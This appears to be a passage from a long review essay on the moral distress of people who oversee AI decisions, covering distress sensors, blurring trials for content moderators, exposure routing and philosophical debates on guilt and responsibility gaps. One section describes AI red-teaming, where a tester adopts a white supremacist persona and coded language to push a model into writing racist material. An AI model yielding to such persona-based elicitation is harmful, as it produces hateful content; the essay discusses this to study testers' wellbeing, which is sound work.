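Sensors can measure arousal and, with some success, mental workload, but moral distress is harder to isolate. In the cheating experiment, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould recorded the students' sweating and heart activity, and included a third group who did the same sums with no opportunity to cheat. Students facing real temptation sweated more than those who only imagined it, but not significantly more than those just doing arithmetic. A system that measured only sweat could easily misclassify mental effort as moral distress.

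Two measures of heart activity did differ between the tempted students and those doing ordinary sums. In one of them, the strength of the heart's contractions, the groups differed by about one standard deviation. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen tempted student would react more strongly than a randomly chosen student from the other group about 76% of the time. This is well above chance, but the groups were small, and many predictions about individuals would still be wrong.

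The signals also didn't show whether the tempted students felt guilt at the thought of cheating, fear of getting caught or excitement about the money. Guilt and fear can both make the heart pound, and they differ largely in whether people believe they have done wrong or are in danger. Software could try to infer the emotion from context, but it might conclude that a physician who has just approved a ranking feels guilty, because she is in no physical danger, when she is actually afraid of a lawsuit. The 2015 experiments suggest that people also interpret their own arousal, since forecasters who attributed it to an unrelated cause predicted that they would cheat more.

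These signals are even harder to interpret in people whose bodies or attention work differently from those of the people the software learned from. Longo warns that systems trained on neurotypical operators may misclassify neurodivergent or disabled ones, who could then needlessly lose control over tasks, face closer supervision or be unfairly judged on their fitness for the job. Longo bases this warning on research on disability and neurodiversity, not on a trial that counted such errors. If a distress monitor had the same fault, an autistic physician who was coping well might lose her most demanding cases because her eye movements looked abnormal, while a colleague in real distress might get no help because his readings looked calm.

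Comparing each overseer's readings with their own usual ones should reduce these errors. But the hospital would have to monitor its staff on ordinary shifts as well as bad ones to learn what is usual, and the law may not allow it to infer their emotions at all.

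## Does acting on a prediction reduce the harm?

An accurate distress estimate is worth having only if someone can use it to help. An organisation could limit what overseers see, warn them, support them afterwards or help them share the decision. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but they gave each one to everyone in a group rather than only to people a system had flagged. The trials can therefore show whether a measure works, but not whether using a distress estimate makes it work better.

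### Blurring and softening disturbing content

Most of the trials involve content moderation. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) estimate that 100,000 people work as commercial content moderators, deciding whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. Moderators act as overseers when software flags a post and they make the final decision.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked online workers to classify nine images each, six of them pornographic or violent. Some workers saw the originals and some saw a fixed blur. Others saw a strong blur that they could adjust with a slider, or could reveal a small area at a time by clicking on it or moving the mouse over it.

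The fixed blur made workers less accurate, by about 12 percentage points at medium strength and 27 at high strength. With the adjustable versions, workers were about as fast and accurate as with the originals. Exhaustion was lowest with the mouse-over version. 18% of the workers who used it agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. Workers with the slider had more positive feelings, but none of the adjustable versions reduced negative ones.

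The exhaustion percentages correspond to 7 of 38 people and 12 of 30. They are also forecasts, because the workers saw nine images and then imagined doing the job all day.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* studied professional moderators at Google. After two weeks with ordinary images, 76 moderators switched to greyscale images and 37 to blurred ones for another two weeks. Greyscale increased their positive feelings, blurring decreased them, and neither changed their negative feelings. Moderators in the blurring group could also remove the blur by moving the mouse over the image, but they found it irritating. A control that seems helpful when people view nine images may become irritating over two weeks of work.

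In a larger and more careful test, Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) randomly assigned 309 people to moderate the same 32 images in their original form, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Participants then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images involuntarily came to mind. Neither greyscale nor blurring reduced anxiety, bad mood or intrusive memories.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves. About 70% chose the originals, and half of those said they wanted to judge the images accurately. People who chose blur or greyscale thought it had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety worsened as much as everyone else's. They also found their intrusive memories more distressing than the others did, perhaps because people sensitive to such images were more likely to choose those formats.

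Participants who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. The blur did not noticeably affect their decisions, but the researchers had chosen a blur mild enough for people to recognise what was in each image. A recognisable image may still be upsetting, but a blur strong enough to hide the upsetting part can also hide what the moderator has to judge. Adjustable blur may ease this conflict, but the new experiments did not test it. They also measured only immediate reactions, mostly among people who had never worked as moderators.

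Softening text had similar results. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 people moderated 100 comments on a fictional news site. For some participants, software hid the group that a hateful comment attacked, paraphrased the offensive words, or did both and let them click to see the original. Among people who read the comments unaltered, the balance of positive over negative feelings fell from 12.0 to 2.0. Among those who used the full system, it fell from 10.4 to −0.3, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Participants using the software rated the comments as less hateful, and 75% agreed that the paraphrasing protected them.

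People in both the image and the text experiments therefore believed they were protected, although the researchers could not detect any protection. A hospital that asked physicians whether they liked its distress software could easily mistake their approval for better health.

Advice to moderators can also fail. Some online guides suggest that they imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) reports an experiment with 202 people in which doing so made no difference to mood, anxiety or intrusive memories.

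### Does seeing less reduce the harm?

Exposure routing, which Devitt recommends for drone crews, makes sense only if people who see fewer disturbing images suffer less.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in lower-paid jobs outside the United States, and compared 19 American moderators with 26 people in technical support or data labelling. In the international group, 48.5% scored above the cut-off for probable depression and 25.9% above the cut-off for probable PTSD. But the number of hours a day people spent on distressing content did not significantly predict either condition. Habitual negative thoughts were the strongest and most consistent predictor. Stress and a tendency to cope by avoidance also mattered, and people who thought wellbeing was a low priority at their workplace were more depressed.

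This doesn't show that exposure is harmless. The international moderators averaged three hours of distressing content a day and the American ones just under five. Gauthier and colleagues think employers' limits on exposure may have kept the range of hours too narrow to reveal an effect. In the international group, each extra hour a day was associated with 0.64 more points on a PTSD questionnaire whose cut-off is 27.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to 1.91. If the effect is linear, four extra hours a day could add almost eight points or none.

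The calculation also adjusted for intrusive memories of the work and how distressing they were. If long hours cause PTSD by causing such memories, the adjustment would hide part of their effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier surveys that did find more distress among moderators with more exposure.

The evidence supports a daily limit more strongly than fine adjustments below it. A company that already caps exposure at three hours might gain more from better managers than from software that redistributes the worst images. Routing would also do little for moral injury caused by the company's own choices. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts argue in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (2026) that staff who protect users can be injured by seeing harms that their company could reduce but decides to ignore. The article is an opinion piece that calls for research, but the problem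 it describes resembles the betrayal by leaders that Shay saw in veterans.

### People who test AI models

Some people produce disturbing content as part of their job. In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model generate harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness before release. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tester who adopts the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist to see whether a model will write racist material. The tester then documents the result and starts again.

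Pendse and colleagues argue that this work carries risks beyond those of moderation because testers take an active part. In earlier research, testers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, although they knew they were talking to software. That knowledge may not protect them. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but still present when she communicated only by text.

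However, stress during an experiment differs from lasting guilt, and testers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there was still little empirical research on the psychological effects of this work.

Blurring an image seems unlikely to help someone who wrote the request that produced it. Pendse and colleagues suggest adapting safeguards from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators, but they argue for this without testing it. Routing software for testers would at least have to count the hours they spend playing a malicious role. If it scored only the model's output, it would rate a shift as easy even when the tester had spent all day trying to elicit abuse from a model that produced none.

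### Warning the overseer

The triage software could show the physician a high distress score before she decides, so she can prepare. There seems to be no trial of such a warning. The nearest evidence concerns trigger warnings, which are notices that upsetting material follows. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that these warnings made people more anxious beforehand and gave them little or no protection from the material.

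People may still want to be warned. One participant in the hate speech experiment liked having time to prepare before revealing an offensive comment. But the group that had this option felt no better at the end than the group that read every comment unaltered.

The comparison works best when an overseer is about to see something terrible and can only brace for it, like a sensor operator who has to watch the aftermath of a strike. It is weaker for the physician, whose distress comes from having made a choice. A warning might prompt her to check the ranking again or call a colleague, which might leave her with less to reproach herself for later. Any benefit would come from the second check or the colleague's help, and the hospital could offer both without a score.

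The extra anxiety could also do more damage in her case, because she would be choosing between two patients, while someone in a trigger-warning experiment usually has nothing important to decide. A trial of distress warnings would therefore have to measure how well overseers decide as well as how they feel.

### Support afterwards

The hospital could contact the physician the next morning if her score is high. Whether that helps depends on what the hospital offers her.

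A well-known option is single-session debriefing, in which a counsellor takes someone through a traumatic event soon after it happens. Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials for the Cochrane Collaboration in 2002 and found no evidence that it prevented PTSD. In one trial, people who received it were more likely to have PTSD a year later. The trials covered traumas such as accidents and burns, so they don't directly test support for someone who feels guilty about a decision. They are still a good reason not to make a single compulsory session the automatic response to a high score.

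Breaks have mixed results. Park and colleagues describe one experiment in which pleasant videos improved the mood of people labelling footage of car accidents, and another in which cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating abusive text.

Talking to friends and family may be more useful. In the international group that Gauthier and colleagues surveyed, moderators who had discussed their job with more people had fewer symptoms of PTSD and depression. The American group showed no significant link, and the international result may be due to people talking more when they feel well. But Pendse and colleagues point out that many moderators have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A company could relax these without making predictions about any moderator.

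Gauthier and colleagues also recommend training in cognitive restructuring, a therapy technique that teaches people to examine and revise negative thoughts. The technique suits beliefs such as "I'm a loser", one of the thoughts they measured, but it is less suitable if the physician is thinking that she approved a ranking and a patient died, because that is true. Mattson and colleagues' warning about arguing away proportionate guilt applies to software that sends overseers to therapy as much as to therapists.

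Programmes that address moral injury by name are recent. *Moral injury in healthcare workers* (2026) presents an intervention meant to reduce distress among staff in places such as hospitals and nursing homes. A hospital assessing such a programme should look for a comparison group, since many people recover from moral distress without treatment.

### Sharing the decision

Like overseers, patients' relatives may have to live with decisions about someone else's treatment. When patients can't speak for themselves and have left no clear instructions, a relative often has to say what the patient would have wanted. Relatives frequently guess wrong, and the experience can distress them long afterwards.

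Ethicists have proposed software called a patient preference predictor, partly to relieve this burden. It would estimate what a patient would have chosen, based on facts about the patient and data on what people in similar circumstances want.

Suppose a daughter has to decide whether her father should stay on a ventilator, and the software gives an 80% probability that he would have refused. If she already thought he would refuse, the estimate may reassure her. If she thought he would want to continue, she has to choose between what she knows of him and the prediction, and she may doubt herself either way. Even if the software's probabilities are accurate, the prediction is wrong for one in five patients given that estimate.

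Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 publications on AI in clinical ethics. Some expected preference predictors to comfort relatives, while others expected them to increase stress by undermining relatives' confidence. Only one of the 44 was based on empirical research, and the preference predictor was still hypothetical when the reviewers searched the literature in September 2022.

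A later survey, *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, asked 400 German anaesthesiologists and internists what they thought of the idea. Physicians who found ethically difficult situations stressful were slightly more favourable, but the correlation was only 0.10, or about 1% of the variation in their views. Stress was just as weakly correlated with support for clinical ethics services, in which trained people help staff and families talk through a case. Overall, physicians preferred these services to the software, and 92% of those without access to one saw a need for it.

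The survey measured attitudes to a hypothetical tool, not whether using one relieved distress. There still seems to be no study showing that a preference predictor reduces the distress of relatives or clinicians.

If one did, the result would not carry over easily to distress estimates. A preference predictor gives the daughter information about her father, so any comfort would come from having better reason to believe she did what he wanted. A distress score contains no information about either of the physician's patients, and a preference predictor would not help her either if both patients wanted the bed.

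### What a trial of exposure routing would have to measure

Routing moves disturbing work from one person to another, so a trial that followed only the people relieved of that work would exaggerate the benefit. Researchers would have to add up distress across the whole team. Whether the total falls depends on how harm builds up with exposure.

Suppose two moderators have ten disturbing images to review. One can review all ten, or each can review five. The table shows the team's total distress under three assumptions about harm, where x is the number of images one person sees.

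| How harm builds up | Distress for one person | One person sees all ten | Each person sees five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image does the same harm | x | 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Each image does more harm than the last | x²/10 | 10 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |
| The first few images do most of the harm | √(10x) | 10 | 7.1 + 7.1 = 14.1 |

If people get used to disturbing images, splitting the images between two moderators increases total distress. It can also change how many people suffer lasting harm. Suppose lasting harm occurs when a person's distress exceeds a certain level. If every image causes the same distress, splitting the images leaves the total unchanged but can keep both moderators below that level. If the first few images cause most of the distress, splitting them can harm two people instead of one. A trial would therefore have to report the number of people seriously harmed as well as total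 distress.

A trial would also have to separate the benefit of predicting distress from the benefit of sharing the work. One set of teams could carry on as usual, a second could divide disturbing work equally, and a third could divide it according to each person's estimated distress. If the second and third did equally well, the company could stop estimating distress. Researchers should assign whole teams to each method, because moving images away from one moderator changes the workload of the others.

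*On the Design of Strategic Task Recommendations for Sustainable Crowdsourcing-Based Content Moderation* proposes giving tired workers easier tasks, such as labelling animals, until they recover. A fourth set of teams could test this scheme, which is purely mathematical. The paper notes that there is little or no open data on the mental state of real moderators, mainly because of privacy concerns.

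The counts of toxic posts in *Towards a Better Modqueue* could confirm that the software changed which moderators saw which posts, but they measure exposure, not distress. Questionnaire results can also differ from clinical diagnoses. Of the 19 American moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study, five scored above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but only one met the criteria when a trained clinician interviewed them. A trial should interview at least some participants, and ask about guilt and betrayal separately from fear. It should also last for months, since *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) reports that few studies follow moderators over time.

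Measuring the effect on turnover would take a large trial. Suppose 30% of moderators normally leave within a year and routing would reduce this to 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many people:

7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

The factor 7.84 comes from the chosen chance of detection and significance level. Assigning whole teams would increase the required sample size, because people on the same team tend to have similar experiences. A large platform could run a study of that size, but a single hospital could not. Researchers would also have to keep in touch with people who resign, because if the most distressed moderators leave, the average distress of those who remain will fall even if routing has helped nobody.

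## Is an overseer's guilt something to be prevented?

A trial that counted every fall in guilt as a success would assume that overseers should feel less guilt, and philosophers disagree about whether they should. Some think people suffer needlessly over choices that nobody could have got right, and that machines could spare them that. Others think that anyone who decides another person's fate should be troubled by it, even after deciding correctly.

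### The case for relief

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn from experience. He thought people must either give up these machines or accept some harms for which nobody is answerable. Most later writers have looked for ways to close the gap. Others deny that it exists. They argue that if nobody deserves blame for a harm, the wish to blame someone is mistaken. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some of these gaps are welcome.

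His first premise is that many moral choices are tragic. Two obligations conflict, neither cancels the other, and failing to meet one leaves a "remainder", such as lasting regret. Medical triage is his main example. A physician who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, still feels an obligation to the one who dies.

Some philosophers reply that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the physician never had a duty to save both. Others say that the right choice is simply to save whichever patient stands to gain more years of healthy life. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams. A man who thinks he married on a Friday, and then learns it was a Saturday, drops the mistaken belief completely. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like the second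 case. The philosopher Lisa Tessman adds that people are not interchangeable, so helping one patient does not fulfill a duty to another. For readers who remain unconvinced, Danaher suggests that it may be enough if such choices seem tragic, because people will suffer over them either way.

His second premise is that people cope with tragic choices in three ways, all of them flawed. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which keeps them cheerful and able to act but depends on denial. They can delegate the choice, which relieves them but may concentrate the burden on somebody else (his example is content moderators). Or they can take responsibility, which builds character but exposes them to distress and unfair blame.

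The third premise is that a machine can make a tragic choice without suffering over it, so delegating the choice to one does not pass the distress to another person. Much of this benefit would disappear if everyone then looked for a human to blame. Danaher concludes that people should sometimes accept that a choice was nobody's responsibility.

He limits the claim to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take account of the competing values. Even then, people who delegate too often may lose the capacity for moral judgment, which is known as moral deskilling. The argument would also fail for a machine that could itself suffer.

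### Four objections to delegation

Danaher considers four objections. One is that nobody needs AI for this, because a lottery can settle a choice between equal claims. He accepts that lotteries are sometimes best. But many tragic choices, such as how to divide a budget among hospitals, involve unequal claims and more facts than a person can weigh.

Another objection, from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that managers who hand a decision to a machine remain as responsible for the outcome as if they had decided themselves. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for choosing to delegate, but thinks that choice can be blameless even if nobody wanted the outcome. For example, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field do not have to answer for where the line falls. Danaher also doubts that anyone should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice.

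The third objection concerns "agency laundering", in which an organisation uses a machine to hide its own part in a harm. After Facebook's recommendation system facilitated antisemitic advertisements, the company pointed to the system's complexity, and critics accused it of agency laundering. Danaher replies that if a choice really is tragic, there is no responsibility worth hiding. He wants organisations to establish openly that a choice is tragic before they delegate it, so that they can't abuse this excuse. Social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm without making any individual liable.

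Finally, machines might make tragic choices harder to bear, because designers have to spell out trade-offs that people usually leave vague. Research on software that scores the risk of reoffending showed that a system cannot satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once. A programmer may have to choose among these standards, a choice that a judge can avoid thinking about. Danaher concedes this, but notes that designers can also build systems that do not reveal how they weigh competing values. He thinks this opacity is sometimes an advantage in tragic choices.

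This last reply is hard to accept in a hospital. Opacity that spared the staff would also keep a dead patient's family from finding out why someone else got the bed, and the hospital might never notice that its rankings were unfair.

The premises are also in tension. If the remainder is real, the hospital still owes something to the second patient, whoever or whatever made the choice, and delegation removes the person who feels that obligation without fulfilling it. If the choice only seems tragic, there is no such obligation, but then a physician who learned to see it as an ordinary decision would be right and would not need a machine to relieve her.

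The physician on the night shift got none of the relief that Danaher has in mind. She had to approve the ranking, so she remained responsible even though the software had done most of the deciding. His argument supports letting reliable software make some of these choices alone. It gives the hospital no reason to require her approval and then manage how she feels about it.

### Agent-regret and dirty hands

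Williams's best-known example of agent-regret is a lorry driver who runs over a child. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) discusses a version in which the driver is sober, attentive and travelling at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him. A passer-by might be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver has to live with having killed the child.

Williams expected other people to console the driver and thought they would be right to, but he also expected them to have doubts about a driver who accepted their consolation too readily. On this view, the feeling should ease with time and other people's help, but something would be wrong if the driver had never had it. Giving him a drug that prevented it before he climbed down from the cab would not be kind in the way that consoling him is.

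Sussman asks whether the feeling is rational, given that the driver caused the death but is not morally responsible for it. One possible answer is that people understand themselves partly through their actions, and having killed a child is now a fact about the driver's life, whether or not he was at fault. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* takes up this theme of self-understanding and draws on tort law and restorative justice for ways to respond to such people without blaming them. In the physician's case, the hospital might offer to arrange a meeting with the second patient's family. This would acknowledge her part in what happened, unlike a report that the software worked as intended.

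Unlike the driver, who never chose the child's death, the politician in a 1973 essay by the political philosopher Michael Walzer knowingly does something terrible. The politician's forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes torture is wrong but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks he may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He calls this the problem of dirty hands, and he thinks the politician's guilt is a sign that he is a moral person. Williams adds a practical reason to prefer such politicians. Only those who are reluctant to do something disagreeable when it is necessary are likely to refuse when it isn't.

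The physician's position is somewhere between these two. She harmed nobody deliberately and did not cause the shortage of beds. But unlike the driver, she knew when she acted that somebody would go without a bed.

### Distress as a sign of character

In his doctoral dissertation, Tigard (2018) argues that moral distress has positive value. He defines it as a conflict between a painful emotion, such as guilt, and the person's judgment that they did no wrong or can do nothing to improve the situation.

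He begins with a dramatised account of real events involving an intensive care nurse he calls Maryann. One of her patients was in agony from opioid withdrawal. The other nurses had given him no pain relief because they thought he just wanted to get high. Maryann had permission to treat him and gave him a modest dose of methadone. The next day she learned that he had died, partly because of the methadone. She still thought she had done the right thing, but could not stop blaming herself. After similar situations followed, she began to have nightmares, took leave and eventually gave up nursing.

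Tigard accepts that such feelings are painful, but argues that emotions reveal what people care about. A nurse who gets angry when a family insists on aggressive treatment that the patient would have refused shows that she cares about the patient's wishes. Feeling nothing would suggest that she did not care. He therefore sees distress as part of having a good character, and thinks it can also help people mature. He is more worried about compassion fatigue, in which clinicians become less able to care. In his view, the problem with moral distress lies mainly in the circumstances that cause it, and hospitals need not try to relieve the feeling directly.

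This argument supports being capable of distress, but it does not show that more distress is better. Maryann's concern for her patients would have been just as clear if she had lost a week's sleep instead of her career, and her later patients would still have had a nurse who took their pain seriously. Devitt's ideal, in which drone operators feel responsible without suffering injury, conflicts only with the argument's advice to leave the feeling alone.

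Distress can also show that people care without showing that they are right to feel so bad. Tigard accepts that someone could be morally distressed over spilt milk, if they were sensitive enough to feel that spilling it was wrong. The feeling would be genuine but irrational, and it would seem reasonable for a friend to try to talk them out of it.

### What do decision-makers owe the people affected?

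Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*), starts from the person whose life the decision changes, rather than the person who makes it. She argues that a defendant facing life in prison, or a patient refused a life-saving treatment, is entitled to a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if an AI system would have reached the same conclusion as a human expert.

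Her reason is that people owe one another "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people as moral agents, whatever they have achieved. A doctor shows it by endorsing a judgment about a particular patient and facing what it will mean for that patient's life. In Susienka's view, an AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. It also bases its predictions on data about people who resemble the patient in certain respects. She adds that people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities.

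Danaher lists drawbacks of delegation for the people who delegate and those who take on the burden, but not for the person affected by the choice. If Susienka is right, Danaher has left out a drawback that remains even when the machine decides well and nobody suffers over the choice.

She allows that the benefits may sometimes outweigh this drawback. People who have experienced biased courts might reasonably prefer an AI judge, and she wants the public to decide which choices are important enough to carry a right to a human decision. She focuses on decisions that leave time for thought, so a choice a physician must make within minutes is a borderline case.

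Adding a human overseer may not satisfy her. She expects that people who can override a system will seldom do so, and she warns that they may become moral crumple zones. A physician who approves a ranking without time to examine it takes the blame if it goes wrong, but may not have given either patient the attention that respect requires.

Susienka thinks that anyone making a life-changing decision about another person should feel something. But respect for that person does not seem to require lasting guilt. A physician could think hard about both patients, explain the decision to the second patient's family in person, feel dreadful that night and recover within a month. The family would have no grounds to object to her recovery, though they would if software had hidden the second patient's condition from her so that she would feel nothing.

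### Guilt as a restraint on killing

The prospect of guilt may also keep people from harming others. Enemark considers drone strikes in which the crew follows the usual principles of just conduct in war by aiming only at combatants and not causing excessive harm to civilians. Crew members may still feel that they have done wrong. Former sensor operator Brandon Bryant described tracking five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. His crew waited until the men were asleep, then killed them. Bryant called this "cowardly murder" and said he suffered from moral injury.

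Enemark treats such a reaction as a moral judgment in its own right, which people can reach even when the rules permitted the killing. He also counts the injury as a harm, and so as a further reason to limit drone strikes. He suggests, for example, forbidding strikes when no friendly ground troops need immediate protection.

Enemark (2023), in *Moralities of Drone Violence*, adds that if governments keep using drone strikes, they should reduce the risk of moral injury to operators but not eliminate it, because the risk restrains conscientious operators and so protects the people they might kill. He favours a proposal by the political scientist Janina Dill to give operators a right of conscientious objection to individual strikes. In 2011, members of a US drone unit reportedly refused to kill Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen because he was an American citizen and they thought it was illegal to kill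 him without trial. The military dismissed the unit's commander, and the CIA took over the job.

His book also describes practices that may ease guilt about killing but do not change or justify the act. Some firing squads load one rifle at random with a dummy round, so that each marksman can hope he did not fire a fatal shot. A former US airman recalled that drone crews sometimes called children on their screens "terrorists in training" because the crews felt they had to dehumanize them.

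Moral injury is still imperfect evidence that a killing was wrong. Bryant may have been reacting to a wrong that the rules of war fail to cover, or he may have been horrified by a justified killing. The absence of guilt proves even less, since people can commit atrocities without feeling any. Enemark offers a conceptual argument and does not try to measure how many operators feel as Bryant did. But if many overseers felt guilty about the same type of case, their organisation would have good reason to re-examine how it handles such cases. It would lose this warning if it used distress estimates only to dull the guilt.

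### Fitting and unfitting guilt

Much of the dispute depends on whether the guilt is deserved. Guilt is fitting if the person did something wrong and is responsible for it, and unfitting otherwise, however natural it may feel. Whether the guilt does any good is a separate question. For example, a driver's unfitting guilt might make him take even more care near schools.

Two other physicians at the same hospital illustrate the difference. Dr A sees a warning that the software has not received the second patient's latest blood test, but she dismisses it without reading it and approves the ranking. Dr B sees no warning and approves the ranking too. The laboratory has mixed up two samples, and she could not have discovered this from her screen or at the bedside. In both cases the patient who is refused the bed dies, and the correct test result would have reversed the ranking.

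Suppose both physicians feel guilt of 8 out of 10, and the software predicted an 8 for each. Both predictions are accurate, but only Dr A's guilt is fitting. Dr B may have reason for agent-regret, because she approved the ranking that kept the patient from getting the bed, but she has nothing to reproach herself for.

| | Feels severe guilt | Feels little guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a warning | Guilt is fitting | Guilt is missing |
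| Could not have known | Guilt is unfitting | Nothing to correct |

A distress estimate can at best tell a hospital whether a physician will feel guilty, not whether she deserves to. More data on how physicians feel will not change this, because developers would judge the software by how closely its predictions match those feelings. A low distress score would be accurate for a physician who ignored a warning and felt fine, even if she deserved to feel guilty.

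The physician on the night shift does not fit neatly into either row, because she ignored no warning but knew that one patient would lose out. If tragic choices leave a moral remainder, some painful feeling is fitting even though she chose correctly. If they do not, her position is the same as Dr B's. Philosophers have not settled this question, and a hospital should not leave it to a software supplier by default.

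### Can an organisation relieve only unfitting guilt?

A hospital that acts before the decision cannot compromise by relieving Dr B and leaving Dr A alone, because whether the guilt will be fitting depends partly on what the physician is about to do. When the ranking appears on her screen, Dr A has not yet ignored the warning. Anything that dulls guilt in advance, such as hiding a patient's name or spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it, will dull both fitting and unfitting guilt.

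After the decision, the hospital could examine the records and sort the cases. Suppose 1,000 overseers feel guilty, the guilt is unfitting in 800 cases, and a review classifies 90% of each group correctly. The hospital would relieve 720 people who did nothing wrong and 20 who did. It would withhold relief from 180 people who were at fault and 80 who were not. The share of blameless people among those left without relief would be:

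80 / (180 + 80) ≈ 31%

If staff knew how the scheme worked, anyone who received no support would conclude that the hospital blamed them. On these illustrative figures, almost a third of those people would be innocent. The hospital also has an interest in the verdict, because it may prefer blaming Dr A for dismissing the warning to admitting that the software produced forty warnings a night, almost all of them trivial.

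A more promising approach is to choose a form of relief that works only when the guilt is unfitting. The hospital can truthfully tell Dr B that the laboratory mixed up the samples and nobody in her position could have known. It has no equivalent truth to tell Dr A, so it does not need to decide in advance who deserves comfort. This will not always work, because in Tigard's account people in moral distress often already believe that they did nothing wrong, and Dr B may know all the facts and still be distressed.

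Dr A may need help too. She may deserve some guilt, but that doesn't mean she deserves a breakdown. Moral injury is strongly associated with suicidal thoughts, so the hospital should not make support conditional on innocence. If Dr A comes to believe that she is beyond forgiveness, a therapist can challenge that belief without denying that she ignored a warning. She might also tell the family what happened. Tigard argues that clinicians who take the blame for an error can help patients and families move forward.

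None of these philosophers gives a reason to allow mistakes so that people will feel guilty about them. The hospital could remove the trivial warnings and require physicians to open the serious ones before they approve a ranking. If the next physician reads the warning and corrects the ranking, she will have one less reason to feel guilty, without anyone having to manage her feelings.

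## Does relieving overseers of moral weight weaken their judgment?

Williams and Enemark value guilt partly because they expect it to stop people from doing harm too readily. This is a causal claim, so experiments can help test it even if philosophers never agree on who deserves to feel guilty.

The claim has four steps. Overseers feel less responsible for the outcome of a decision when a machine helps with it. They therefore expect to feel less guilt. With less guilt to fear, they check less, hesitate less and refuse less often. As a result, they let more bad recommendations through. If all four steps hold, a hospital that eased the physician's anticipated guilt would weaken the safeguard she is there to provide. Researchers have fairly good evidence for the first step, mixed evidence for the last, and very little for the two in between.

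### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from the consequences of their actions. The interface separates the user from the victim, and the automated recommendation gives the user something else to hold responsible. Cummings compares the computer to an extra member of a group, since people tend to feel less responsible for a task when others share it.

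*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, explains why people could be tempted to defer to a machine even when they have good reason not to. If they rely on their own judgment and the result is disastrous, they may face remorse, but if they defer, they can share the blame with the machine.

Cummings's evidence is mostly about distance. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight. Cummings also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers almost never refuse to fire from long range. But drone crews can see their victims from far away, and most of the crew members Campo interviewed reacted emotionally to their first kill. Neither Milgram nor Grossman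 studied what happens when a computer recommends the harmful act, which is the part of the theory that matters most for decision support.

### Do people feel less responsible when a machine helps?

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested this on 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants played drone pilots who had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI system. In some scenarios the right decision was clear. In others, attacking might harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back might endanger allied troops. After seeing the outcome of each decision, participants rated how responsible they felt, from −100 to 100.

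The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, a statistically significant difference but a small one on a 200-point scale. Having less time also lowered the ratings by about 2 points. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the AI on these choices, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a small effect.

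Having a real choice may affect how responsible overseers feel more than having help does. In *Don't blame me*, the experiment on restricting overseers' options, 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and had seven seconds to choose an action whenever the drone got into trouble. In the last video, every action led to a crash, so everyone had a bad outcome to judge. Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly.

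The participants with one option also made the most accurate decisions, but this is weak evidence that people who feel less responsible can still oversee well. The simulated AI never ruled out the correct action, so in the earlier videos the only available button was always the right one, and someone who felt no responsibility at all could have pressed it. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and unaided people 85%, the same restriction would have caused more crashes, however responsible the participants felt.

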